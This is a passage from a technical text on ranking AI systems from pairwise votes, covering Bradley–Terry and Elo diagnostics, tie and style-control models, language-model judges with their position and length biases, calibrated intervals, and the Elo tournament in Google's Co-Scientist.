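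If all pairs of systems are compared equally often or weighted equally, the ranking orders the systems by their average win rate against the others in the set, whether or not the model fits. When the model fits poorly, the gap between two scores is harder to interpret, because the direct win rate between the two systems may be quite different from the one the gap implies.

### Which checks work with Elo ratings

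Some of these checks need only a win probability for each vote, which Elo provides. Others rely on properties that only maximum-likelihood scores have.

| Check | What it needs | Can it use Elo ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the next vote | A prediction made before the vote | Yes |
| Calibration plot or slope | Predictions and outcomes | Yes |
| Pair residuals | Expected and observed wins | Yes, but rating noise inflates them |
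| Direct against indirect log-odds, sums around loops, Toyoda's test | Win counts for each pair | No ratings needed |
| p-values from deviance or likelihood ratios | Maximum-likelihood fits | No |
| Sandwich intervals and influence scores | Slopes that add up to zero at the fitted scores | No |

Elo has a small advantage in the first two rows because it predicts each vote before learning from it. Its log loss and calibration slope therefore measure out-of-sample prediction without held-back data. To get the same measures for a Bradley–Terry model, an analyst has to set votes aside or refit the model as votes arrive.

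Analysts can also compute the deviance from Elo ratings, but it then no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. At K = 16, the rating gap between two equally strong systems keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 53 points. An error of that size adds about 2.2 to the deviance of a pair with 100 votes and about 220 to that of a pair with 10,000, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. The deviance would therefore measure noise in the ratings rather than the fit of the model. Averaging the ratings over many vote orders with a small K brings them close to the maximum-likelihood scores and makes the deviance approximately usable, but fitting Bradley–Terry directly is simpler.

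Tang and colleagues' second test adds Elo ratings as predictors in a likelihood fit. An operator can use it to check for drift, but needs the full ordered list of votes. A site that discards each vote after updating the ratings can still track log loss and calibration. To look for cycles later, it would also have to keep the number of wins for each pair.

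## Adding ties, style and task to the model

When a check fails, the pattern of the failure usually shows which term the model lacks. For example, if longer answers win more often than the systems' scores predict, the analyst can add a term for the difference in length.

| What the check finds | Term to add | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Many ties, which the formula cannot predict | Tie parameter | One, or a few per system |
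| The output shown first wins too often | Position term | One |
| Longer or more heavily formatted answers win too often | Difference in that feature | One per feature |
| All systems that use a certain tool do better than predicted | Score for each component | One per component |
| A pair's result depends on the language or task | Separate scores for each group | One per system and group |
| Residuals form cycles | Extra numbers for each system | Two or more per system |

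An extra term always improves the fit to the votes used for fitting. On average, a useless parameter raises the total log-likelihood of those votes by about 0.5 and lowers that of an equal number of new votes by about 0.5. The analyst therefore sets some votes aside, fits the model with and without the term to the rest, and keeps the term only if it lowers the log loss on the votes set aside. All votes by one person, or on one prompt, should go to the same side of the split. Otherwise a flexible model can lower the log loss by learning the tastes of people whose votes are on both sides.

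The size of the gain matters as well as its significance. For a feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient of γ lowers the log loss by at most about γ²/8 per vote between evenly matched systems. On Tang and colleagues' Arena data, Elo ratings lower the log loss by 0.032 per vote relative to a coin flip. With 100,000 votes, a further reduction of 0.0002 per vote from a single parameter is highly significant, but it is less than 1% of the gain from Elo ratings.

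### Two models for ties

Counting ties as half-wins leaves the model unable to predict how often judges will declare a tie. Two older extensions add a tie parameter ν. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two outputs falls below a threshold, ln ν. With π = exp(θ), their formulas are:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

P(j wins) = πⱼ / (νπᵢ + πⱼ)

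A tie takes the remaining probability, so ν = 1 means no ties. Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Here ν = 0 means no ties. Both models predict the most ties between equal systems, but they differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. The table shows each model fitted to the earlier record of 50 wins for A, 30 for B and 20 ties.

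| Method | A's lead | Predicted ties between equal systems | Predicted ties at a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie as half a win | 70 points | – | – |
| Rao–Kupper | 74 points | 20.9% | 7.1% |
| Davidson | 89 points | 20.5% | 12.9% |

In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is πᵢ/πⱼ regardless of the number of ties, so with two systems the model gives the same lead as dropping the ties.

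Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 systems, of which 20.4% were ties. One tie parameter for all pairs predicted the ties poorly, so they gave each pair its own threshold. To avoid fitting 3,455 separate thresholds, they built each one from a few numbers per system:

threshold for i and j = gᵢ·φⱼ + gⱼ·φᵢ

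The numbers in g are fitted, while φ comes from fixed cosine waves. The next table shows the results for the Rao–Kupper version. For the last two columns, the model was fitted to 90% of the votes and tested on the other 10%.

| Tie numbers per system | Log loss per vote, all votes | Error in ties per pair, held-out votes | Divergence from observed shares, held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number shared by all | 1.0095 | 67.4 | 3.16 |
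| 1 | 1.0106 | 74.3 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1.0055 | 32.1 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 1.0050 | 66.4 | 4.14 |

Using ten numbers per system raises the total log-likelihood by about 5,500, far more than the roughly 645 that 1,289 useless parameters would add. Going from 10 to 20 numbers per system adds about 690 more, roughly what chance alone would produce, and doubles the held-out error in ties.

On held-out votes, the ten-number model reduces the error in ties, which depends mostly on pairs with many votes, but not the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts every pair equally. Davidson's model with one number per system had the lowest divergence (multiplied by 100) of all the versions with ties, at 2.76 compared with 3.28 for a single shared number. The evidence therefore supports a few tie numbers per system but not 20. The paper's claim that errors fall by two orders of magnitude refers to the votes used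 for fitting, where a model with that many parameters can match each system's total number of ties almost exactly.

The model with one number per system fits worse than the model with a single shared number, although it has 128 more parameters. This can happen because the cosine waves cannot produce a constant threshold, so the larger model doesn't include the smaller one as a special case. The waves also depend on the order in which the systems are listed, so a different order could change the fit.

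Ameli and colleagues also allowed correlations between systems. If the noise for two systems in Thurstone's model is positively correlated, the difference between them varies less, and the better system wins more often than the gap in scores implies. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern among versions of one system. The extended model divides each gap by the standard deviation of the difference. Adding the correlations to the half-win model cut the typical error in wins per pair from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes, where the divergence rose slightly.

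None of these changes affected the ranking much. Across all 30 versions, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between any two rankings was at least 0.96, so at most about 165 of the 8,256 pairs of systems swapped places, mostly in the lower ranks. An operator who only needs a ranking can keep counting ties as half-wins. A tie parameter is worth adding to estimate how often users will see no difference.

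### Position and style as extra columns

Position and style enter the same logistic regression as additional columns. If A is the output shown first, the model becomes:

ln(odds that A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + δ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here δ is the advantage of being shown first. Each z is the difference between the two outputs on one feature, such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature.

If the first output wins 55% of votes between equal systems, δ is about 0.20, or 35 points. Showing the outputs in random order gives each system this advantage about equally often, so leaving δ out hardly changes the scores. Leaving it out matters when one system usually comes first, and δ can be much larger when the judge is a language model. Human voters on the French site Compar:IA showed no sign of favoring the first output. It won 49.94% of the 137,113 votes that were not ties, well within the chance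 variation of about 0.26 percentage points around 50%.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to Arena's fit: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature's z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then standardised. Before standardising, a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

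Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer therefore has a 43-point advantage and wins about 56% of votes between equal systems. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. Removing length from the model raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent effect of formatting was due to length. By the γ²/8 rule, length can lower the log loss by up to 0.008 per vote, about a quarter of the reduction from the systems' ratings on Tang and colleagues' votes.

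Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The post also reports that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its table shows the model staying 6th overall and rising only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and the answer's tone to the model. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But once the fit accounted for length, formatting and which system wrote the answer, no tone coefficient was larger than 0.043, compared with 0.238 for length.

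### Features and ranks on Compar:IA and DSArena

*What Wins a Vote?* applies the method to the Compar:IA votes and adds measures of language, including vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
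|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for bold, headers and lists shrink as the model includes more features, because answers that have one of these features tend to have the others. Much of the apparent effect of style also comes from differences between systems. If the regression leaves out the systems' scores, vocabulary variety appears to raise the odds of winning by 32.3% instead of 16.8%.

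Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral's `mistral-large-2512` from 3rd to 24th among 116 systems and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 systems by ten places or more.

The study also tested whether formatting features interact, by adding all ten products of pairs of features. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 60.6 on ten degrees of freedom, which is highly significant. But the log-likelihood improved by only 0.0002 per vote across 137,113 votes, and the researchers reasonably left the products out. They judged the length and language features on the same votes used for fitting, where these features raised the share of correctly predicted votes from 63.5% to 64.2%. Without a held-out comparison, it is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to new votes.

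DSArena's voters compare complete data analyses, so Sun and colleagues used features such as running time and the number of figures. They took the logarithm of each feature before computing the difference, and included a position term. The table shows odds ratios, with 95% intervals, for a one-standard-deviation difference.

| Feature | Entered alone | With all nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1.83 (1.56–2.17) | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
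| Figures | 1.51 (1.29–1.83) | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Tables | 1.68 (1.46–1.96) | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| Tool calls | 1.48 (1.29–1.72) | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Words | 1.28 (1.11–1.52) | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Pages | 1.31 (1.14–1.55) | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |

Word count seems to help a report win when it is the only feature in the model and to hurt when the other features are included. Its interval on the log scale is also 2.8 times as wide in the joint fit, because long reports tend to have more of the other features too, and 2,038 votes are too few to separate the effects. Sun and colleagues rank the systems without these features, so their study shows which features accompany winning but not which systems would change rank if the model included them.

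### Whether style control removes bias or quality

Suppose A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's, and A wins 55% of the votes between them. A leads by 35 points before adjusting for length. LMSYS's length coefficient accounts for about 43 points, so the adjusted scores put B ahead by about 8. The adjusted scores estimate who would win if both systems wrote equally long answers.

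Whether that is a fairer comparison depends on why longer answers win. If voters simply prefer length, the adjustment removes a bias. But LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment then penalises A for something voters were right to value. Running time on DSArena is a clear example of this problem. Users do not enjoy waiting, and only 11% of the votes with a stated reason cited speed, while 61% cited completeness. Running time probably reflects the depth of the analysis, so adjusting for it would remove part of what users wanted.

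DSArena also has some evidence of bias. In 37 comparisons, three language-model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters chose the more correct report in only 15. The sample is small, and the result relies on the language models' judgments of which report was more correct.

Benchmarks with known answers can help test whether style control brings a ranking closer to technical ability. In the Compar:IA study, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, across 38 systems. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for all the features lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested, but every interval for the change included zero. These results provide no evidence that style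 control helps, but there is too little data to rule it out.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing voters the same content with or without formatting, at random. LMSYS and the Compar:IA researchers both propose trials of this kind. Until someone runs them, the Compar:IA researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies style control unless the reader turns it off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with style control and 47th without it.

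### Systems made of parts

An AI agent combines a language model with tools and the software that runs them. An ordinary fit gives the whole agent one score. Arena's extended Bradley–Terry model gives each component its own score and adds them up:

ln(odds that A wins) = (model_A + tool_A) − (model_B + tool_B)

Each row of the regression table has a +1 for every component on one side and a −1 for every component on the other. Agent Arena, which LMArena announced in October 2024, used this regression to rank models, tools and frameworks together.

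The scores can be separated only if the components appear in different combinations. If model M1 always runs with tool T1 and M2 always runs with T2, the votes can show which agent is better but not whether the difference comes from the model or the tool. This can be checked by drawing a line between each model and each tool it has run with. The fit can separate the scores if the lines connect all the models and tools into one network and the votes connect all the agents.

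Suppose all four combinations of two models and two tools compete, where model M1 adds 100 more points to an agent's rating than M2, and tool T1 adds 50 more than T2. The agent that combines M1 with T1 then leads the one that combines M2 with T2 by 150 points and should win 70% of votes. Rating the four agents separately takes three parameters and the component model uses only two, so one degree of freedom remains for a deviance test. The component model would fail this test if, say, M1 worked unusually well with T1, and the analyst could then add a term for that combination.

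Arena also penalises large scores, and for components that always appear together this penalty determines how the credit is divided. If M1 and T1 are jointly worth 100 points, a penalty on squared scores gives each of them 50, whatever their real contributions. A penalty on absolute values leaves the division undetermined, because 50 + 50 and 90 + 10 receive the same penalty.

Arena also describes an online version that updates the component scores after each vote and, like Elo, never converges. Each vote moves every component, so the noise grows with the number of components. An agent with three components moves three times as far as a single rating would, so the step size should be about a third as large.

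### Separate scores for tasks and voters

A single set of scores and a single style coefficient both average over tasks. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation increase in code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding prompts and lowered them by 6.1% for writing prompts, though the researchers sorted the prompts with untested keyword rules. The simplest remedy is to fit the model separately for each task or group of voters.

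Scoring each task separately leaves fewer votes per score, which widens the intervals. On DSArena, GPT-5.6 Terra had 476 votes and a 95% interval 71 points wide, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 102 votes and an interval 146 points wide. If Terra's votes were split evenly among five tasks, each task would have about 95 votes and an interval roughly as wide as Sonnet's.

With votes split equally among G tasks, separate task scores are more accurate on average than one pooled score only if the true task scores typically differ from their mean by more than √(G − 1) times the pooled standard error. Terra's standard error is about 18 points, so five separate scores are worthwhile only if its true task scores typically differ from their mean by more than 36 points. Detecting a difference in a model's strength between two tasks takes four times as many votes as detecting an overall lead of the same size.

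A compromise is to write a system's score in each group as its overall score plus a deviation. A ridge penalty on the deviations keeps groups with few votes close to the overall ranking.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* argues for several rankings instead of one. The researchers fitted 389 rankings to Arena votes grouped by language, language family and task, then searched for a small portfolio of them. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

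That comparison overstates the benefit, because the measure counts whichever of the five rankings best matches each vote's result. A ranking with wide gaps between systems and its reverse would together cover every vote, even if voters chose at random. The researchers also scored the rankings on the votes used to fit them, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 systems. In groups that small, undefeated systems are likely and the fitted gaps can become extremely large.

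The paper also reads conflicting preferences into the fact that 72% of the votes, excluding ties, cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. But voters with identical tastes could produce the same figure when the systems are close, because a 64–36 split cancels 72 of every 100 votes. Stronger evidence is that scores from random groups of votes spread much less than scores from the language groups, although group size also affects the spread. A direct test would check whether scores fitted to one language predict new votes in that language better than the global scores do.

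Prompts grouped by topic may not be similarly easy or hard for the systems. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) uses the comparisons to help form the clusters. Each cluster has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and each prompt belongs to several clusters with different weights. The method refits each cluster's scores, weighting each comparison by its prompt's weight in that cluster. It then moves each prompt's weight towards clusters whose scores predict its comparisons well and whose prompts have similar meanings, and repeats both steps.

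The experiments used benchmark answers scored by an automatic judge, typically with 30 clusters and seven comparisons per prompt, and tested the method on new prompts. The method places each new prompt in a cluster using the prompt's text and one comparison on that prompt. The table shows the percentage gain in ranking quality, measured using the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Benchmark | Clusters from text only, placed by text | Wu and colleagues' clusters, placed by text | Clusters from text only, placed by text and one comparison | Wu and colleagues' clusters, placed by text and one comparison |
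|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 10.5 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 26.2 |
| RouterBench | 6.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 31.1 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 21.0 |

When the method assigns new prompts to clusters by text alone, its clusters are only about one percentage point better than clusters built from text. Almost all of its advantage depends on having a comparison for the new prompt. The method therefore suits a company choosing which model should answer a request, if the company can run a test comparison first. It suits a public voting site less well, because most prompts there receive a single vote.

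Multi-dimensional Elo (mElo) adds extra numbers to the vote-by-vote update and needs no labels for tasks or voters. Each system has a rating r and at least one pair of numbers, u and v:

ln(odds that i wins) = rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

These numbers can represent the 60–40 cycle from the previous section. With equal ratings, the pairs (0.684, 0) for A, (−0.342, 0.592) for B and (−0.342, −0.592) for C give the required log-odds of 0.405 in all three matches. Tang and colleagues' Elo2k uses the same kind of product, but it did not improve held-out predictions of Arena votes.

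## Language models as judges, and rankings of single outputs

A language model can compare outputs far more cheaply than people can. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, paid about $120 for 20,000 comparisons of conference papers. At that price, an analyst can collect enough votes to reduce the sampling error almost to zero. But if the model's judgments differ systematically from people's, more votes won't reduce that difference.

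### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Suppose people split evenly between systems A and B, but a language-model judge picks A in 55% of comparisons because it favours longer answers and A's are longer. The Elo lead estimated from the judge's votes converges to 35 points for A, although the lead among people is zero.

| Judge votes on the pair | A's lead, with 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the human value, 0 |
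|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 ± 68 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 35 ± 22 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 35 ± 7 | 0% |

The intervals describe the judge's preferences correctly, but they become worse estimates of human preferences with every extra vote from the judge. An estimate from 100 human votes on the pair would have a standard error of 35 points, the same size as the judge's error.

The choice of judge can matter much more than this. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* quotes results from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% (±2) of its comparisons under one judge and 49.1% (±2.5) under another, which moved it from 2nd place to 8th. The two win rates are about 236 Elo points apart.

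The same study measured judge error on a larger scale. Eight open-weight language models each judged about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 systems, all of which people had already voted on. The study fitted one set of scores to each judge's verdicts and another to the human votes. With 275 comparisons, the judge-based scores were typically 123 points away from the human-based ones. The error was 47 points with 11,000 comparisons and still 46 with all 25,000. At 25,000 comparisons, each system had about 900 votes from each judge, so sampling error in those votes alone would have produced an average error of only about 9 points.

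### Showing the answers in both orders

Position bias is the easiest judge error to remove. Three of the judges picked the answer shown first in 61–66% of comparisons, and 30–36% of their clear verdicts reversed when the researchers swapped the order.

Analysts can correct for a judge's position bias by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. If the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the analyst enters 60%. Random ordering also cancels position bias over many votes, but running both orders cancels most of it within each pair, which helps when an item has only a few comparisons. Entering the two verdicts as one vote keeps the standard errors from being too small, since both verdicts are about the same two answers.

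Swapping the answers' positions does not correct for a judge's bias toward longer answers, because it doesn't change which answer is longer. When judges gave two answers nearly equal scores, they chose the longer one in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. An analyst can add length to the model as a covariate, but this has the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Soft Bradley–Terry fits

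Language-model judges can indicate how strongly they prefer one answer over another. In this study, each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The researchers averaged the score differences across the criteria and both orders of presenting the answers to get a single gap, s.

An ordinary "hard" fit reduces s to a win, a loss or a tie. Hard fits ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human-based scores, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but spread the scores too widely. On average, the weakest quarter of systems came out 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. A likely reason is that a single judge applies the same standard every time, so it picks the stronger system's answer more consistently than a crowd of people does. People also declared ties in about 40% of these comparisons, which brings the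 human-based scores closer together.

A "soft" fit turns the gap into a probability that A's answer is better:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.2 marks gives q = 52.5% and a gap of 4 marks gives 88%, whereas a hard fit would count both as full wins. The researchers estimated β by maximum likelihood from human votes, leaving out every vote that involved the system under test, and got values from 0.36 to 0.60.

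The Bradley–Terry model stays the same, but the probability q replaces the outcome S in the log-likelihood. The slope therefore becomes q − p, and at the maximum each system's expected wins equal the sum of its q values.

Soft fits cut the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. Against closely matched opponents with known scores, about 37 human votes per system would give an average error of 46 points, and about 240 would give 18. The order of the systems barely changed, and rank correlations moved by at most 0.012. Some of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the human-based scores.

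The judge's strength of preference contributes little to this gain. In a separate test, the researchers replaced every win with 0.75 and every loss with 0.25, ignoring how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the soft fit in the same test. Targets of 0.75 and 0.25 roughly halve the lead between closely matched systems, so most of the improvement comes from shrinking a stretched scale. The comparison favors the fixed targets, because the researchers chose 0.75 after seeing which value best matched the human-based scores.

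Soft fits also overcorrect slightly. They rated the strongest quarter of systems 24 points too low on average and the weakest quarter 12 points too high, so a developer testing a new top system should expect its score to be somewhat too low.

A lower average error can come with a worse ranking. On French-language votes from Compar:IA, the mark gaps of two Qwen judges barely predicted which answer people preferred. Their fitted β fell to about 0.13, which pushed every q towards 50% and all the scores towards the average. The error fell for both judges, but their rank correlations with the human-based scores dropped from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. Even without human votes, there was a warning sign for one of the judges, which changed its winner in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed, almost as often as if it had picked at random.

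### Estimating each judge's reliability

An analyst with several judges can average their verdicts, but this gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call the use of several language-model judges LLM-as-a-jury. Their method, BT-σ, estimates each judge's reliability together with the scores and needs no human votes. Each judge k gets a divisor dₖ:

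P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/dₖ))

The larger a judge's divisor, the closer its preferences stay to 50% for a given difference in quality. Each comparison by judge k adds (q − p)/dₖ to the slope for item i, so judges with small divisors have more influence on the scores. Only the ratios between divisors matter, because doubling all the scores and all the divisors changes no prediction. With a single judge, the divisor therefore has no effect on the ranking.

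The researchers tested the method on single texts from the SummEval benchmark, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. People have rated each summary on four qualities, such as coherence. Eight small open-weight models compared every pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers used the probabilities that each model assigned to its two possible answers. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human ratings.

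| Method | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Average of all judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Hard Bradley–Terry, all judges | 0.473 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry, all judges | 0.494 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry with a divisor for each judge | 0.505 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry, best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.504 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry, worst single judge (Llama-3.2-3B) | 0.157 |

The divisors add about 0.01 to the soft fit, and the jury does no better than its best member. The jury is still useful in practice because an analyst without human ratings does not know which judge is best. On a second benchmark, of chat replies, the divisors improved on the plain soft fit for three of four qualities.

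For six of the eight judges, the hard fit matched human judgments better than the soft one. Qian and colleagues attribute this to inconsistencies in the judges' probabilities, which often imply cycles among three summaries, and to the hard fit discarding the unreliable part of these probabilities. When they combined all eight judges, the inconsistencies partly averaged out and the soft fit did better.

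The divisors measure consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges on SummEval, 1/dₖ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles but at 0.72 with agreement with people. A judge that states more extreme probabilities for the same preferences also gets a smaller divisor, and so more weight, without being right more often. If most judges consistently favour long answers, the fit will treat length as quality. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which no method can overcome using only the judges' votes. Their method also needs the probabilities behind a judge's answer, so they could use only open-weight models.

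Adding judges does not correct a stretched scale either. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, treating eight judges' verdicts as vote shares gave an average error of 43.7 points, while averaging their human-calibrated probabilities gave 15.9. A single judge with calibrated probabilities had an average error of 18.5 points.

### Prediction intervals for human-based scores

None of these remedies shows how far a new system's judge-based score may be from the score that human votes would give it. Bootstrapping the judge's votes cannot show this, because every resample contains the same judge error. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* instead uses conformal prediction, which turns the errors observed on earlier cases into an interval for the next one. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

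1. Collect systems that have both human and judge votes. For each one, compute the gap between its judge-based and human-based scores.
2. Bootstrap the judge's votes to get a standard error for each judge-based score, and divide the size of each gap by that standard error.
3. Sort these ratios. With n systems, take the ratio at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 27 systems this is the 26th smallest.
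4. Collect judge votes for the new system. Its interval is the judge-based score plus or minus the chosen ratio times its own standard error.

If the chosen ratio is 3 and the new system scores 1480 with a standard error of 13, the interval runs from 1441 to 1519. An ordinary 90% interval would be only ±21 points.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new system is no different in kind from the 27 earlier ones. If so, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the combined order, and the chance that it is among the 26 smallest is 26/28, or 93%. This argument does not require normal errors, an unbiased judge or a correct Bradley–Terry model. The interval is meant to cover the score that the human votes produce, including their sampling error. The guarantee is an average over new systems, so coverage could be lower for a particular group, such as the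 strongest ones.

The researchers tested the method by repeatedly splitting the 55 systems into 27 for calibration and 28 for testing. The table shows results in Elo points for four of the eight judges, along with the average of all eight.

| Judge | Average error, hard fit | Average error, soft fit | Interval width, hard fit | Interval width, soft fit | Coverage, soft fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
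| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 212 | 74 | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 249 | 133 | 94.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 | 235 | 143 | 96.4% |
| Average of all eight | 45.9 | 17.9 | 217 | 95 | 94.3% |

Hard fits also reached roughly the intended coverage, because the conformal step widens the interval until it covers the judge's errors. The soft fit's intervals are less than half as wide, but at an average of 95 points, or about ±48, they are still too wide to rank a new system among its neighbours. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, the top 24 systems were within 41 points of one another.

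Coverage fell when the researchers computed the ratio from step 3 on one set of Arena votes and applied it to other data. The nominal 90% intervals covered 71% of systems in a newer Arena set and 82% in Compar:IA. Recomputing the ratio on the new data raised coverage to 94% and 95%, but this requires human votes on some of the systems there. In a third test, the researchers calibrated on systems that appeared before a cutoff date and predicted those that appeared in the following weeks. Intervals from soft fits covered 93% of the later systems, and those from hard fits covered 78%.

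A developer can also break the assumption unintentionally. If a company tunes a system to score higher with the judge, or submits only the highest-scoring of ten variants, the gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings will probably be larger than it was for the calibration systems.

### When each item is a single output

In rankings of single outputs, such as one summary or one research idea, each item usually has few comparisons. With 10 comparisons against equally good items, the 95% margin of error on an item's Elo rating is about ±215 points, and with 40 it is about ±108.

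Comparisons of a single output also share a source of error, because the judge's misreading of that output can affect all of them. If the judge overlooks a flaw in a proof, it will probably overlook it against all 40 opponents. When ranking systems, a misreading of one answer mostly averages out because each system's votes come from many prompts. The Bradley–Terry standard error measures how precisely the comparisons determine the proof's strength according to the judge, and doesn't include the error from missing the flaw.

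### Research hypotheses in Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of cooperating AI agents that propose, criticise and revise research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Elo tournament ranks the hypotheses. *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026), and Google DeepMind (2026) announced that individual researchers could use the system through a tool called Hypothesis Generation.

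Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. A Gemini model compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate of several turns for the top-ranked ones and a single turn for the rest. Newer and higher-ranked hypotheses get more matches, and similar hypotheses are more likely to be paired. The system then uses the top-ranked hypotheses to develop new ones. In 2,000 test matches, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the hypothesis shown second when given a simple comparison prompt, and the debate prompt removed almost all of this bias.

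The starting rating has a strong influence when matches are few. If a hypothesis with a true rating of 1400 starts at 1200 and plays ten matches against opponents correctly rated 1200, with K = 32, its rating will on average reach only about 1268. The starting rating acts like a prior whose strength depends on K and the number of matches, and the final rating does not show how much of its influence remains.

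Gottweis and colleagues report uncertainty at the level of research goals. They divided the hypotheses for each of 203 goals into ten equal groups in order of creation. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. The 95% bands around these curves show how much the averages across goals would vary with a different set of goals. The bands don't show the uncertainty in any single hypothesis's rating, although scientists choose between single hypotheses. In the leukaemia study, for example, oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug candidates.

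The rising ratings also depend on the judge's preferences. Another agent summarises patterns from the debates and passes them to the agents that write new hypotheses, so the system could be learning to match those preferences. The researchers therefore tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions with settled answers, which open research questions lack.

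Human experts provided a weaker check by ranking the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.34. The experts' rankings are therefore compatible with no preference.

A Bradley–Terry fit would suit this tournament. The text of a hypothesis never changes, because the system adds each revision as a new entry, so there is no reason to discount old matches. If the system stores the match results, refitting takes almost no compute. For the hypothesis whose rating should be 1400, a likelihood fit to ten matches would be centred near the right value, with a 95% margin of about ±250 points. In about 6% of cases it would win all ten matches, and the fit would need a penalty to give it a finite score. The fit would also show when two clusters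 of similar hypotheses had rarely met, because the margin for the gap between them would be wide. Most of the ideas near the top would probably be tied, which would be a reason to send the laboratory a varied shortlist.

### Conference papers with 40 comparisons each

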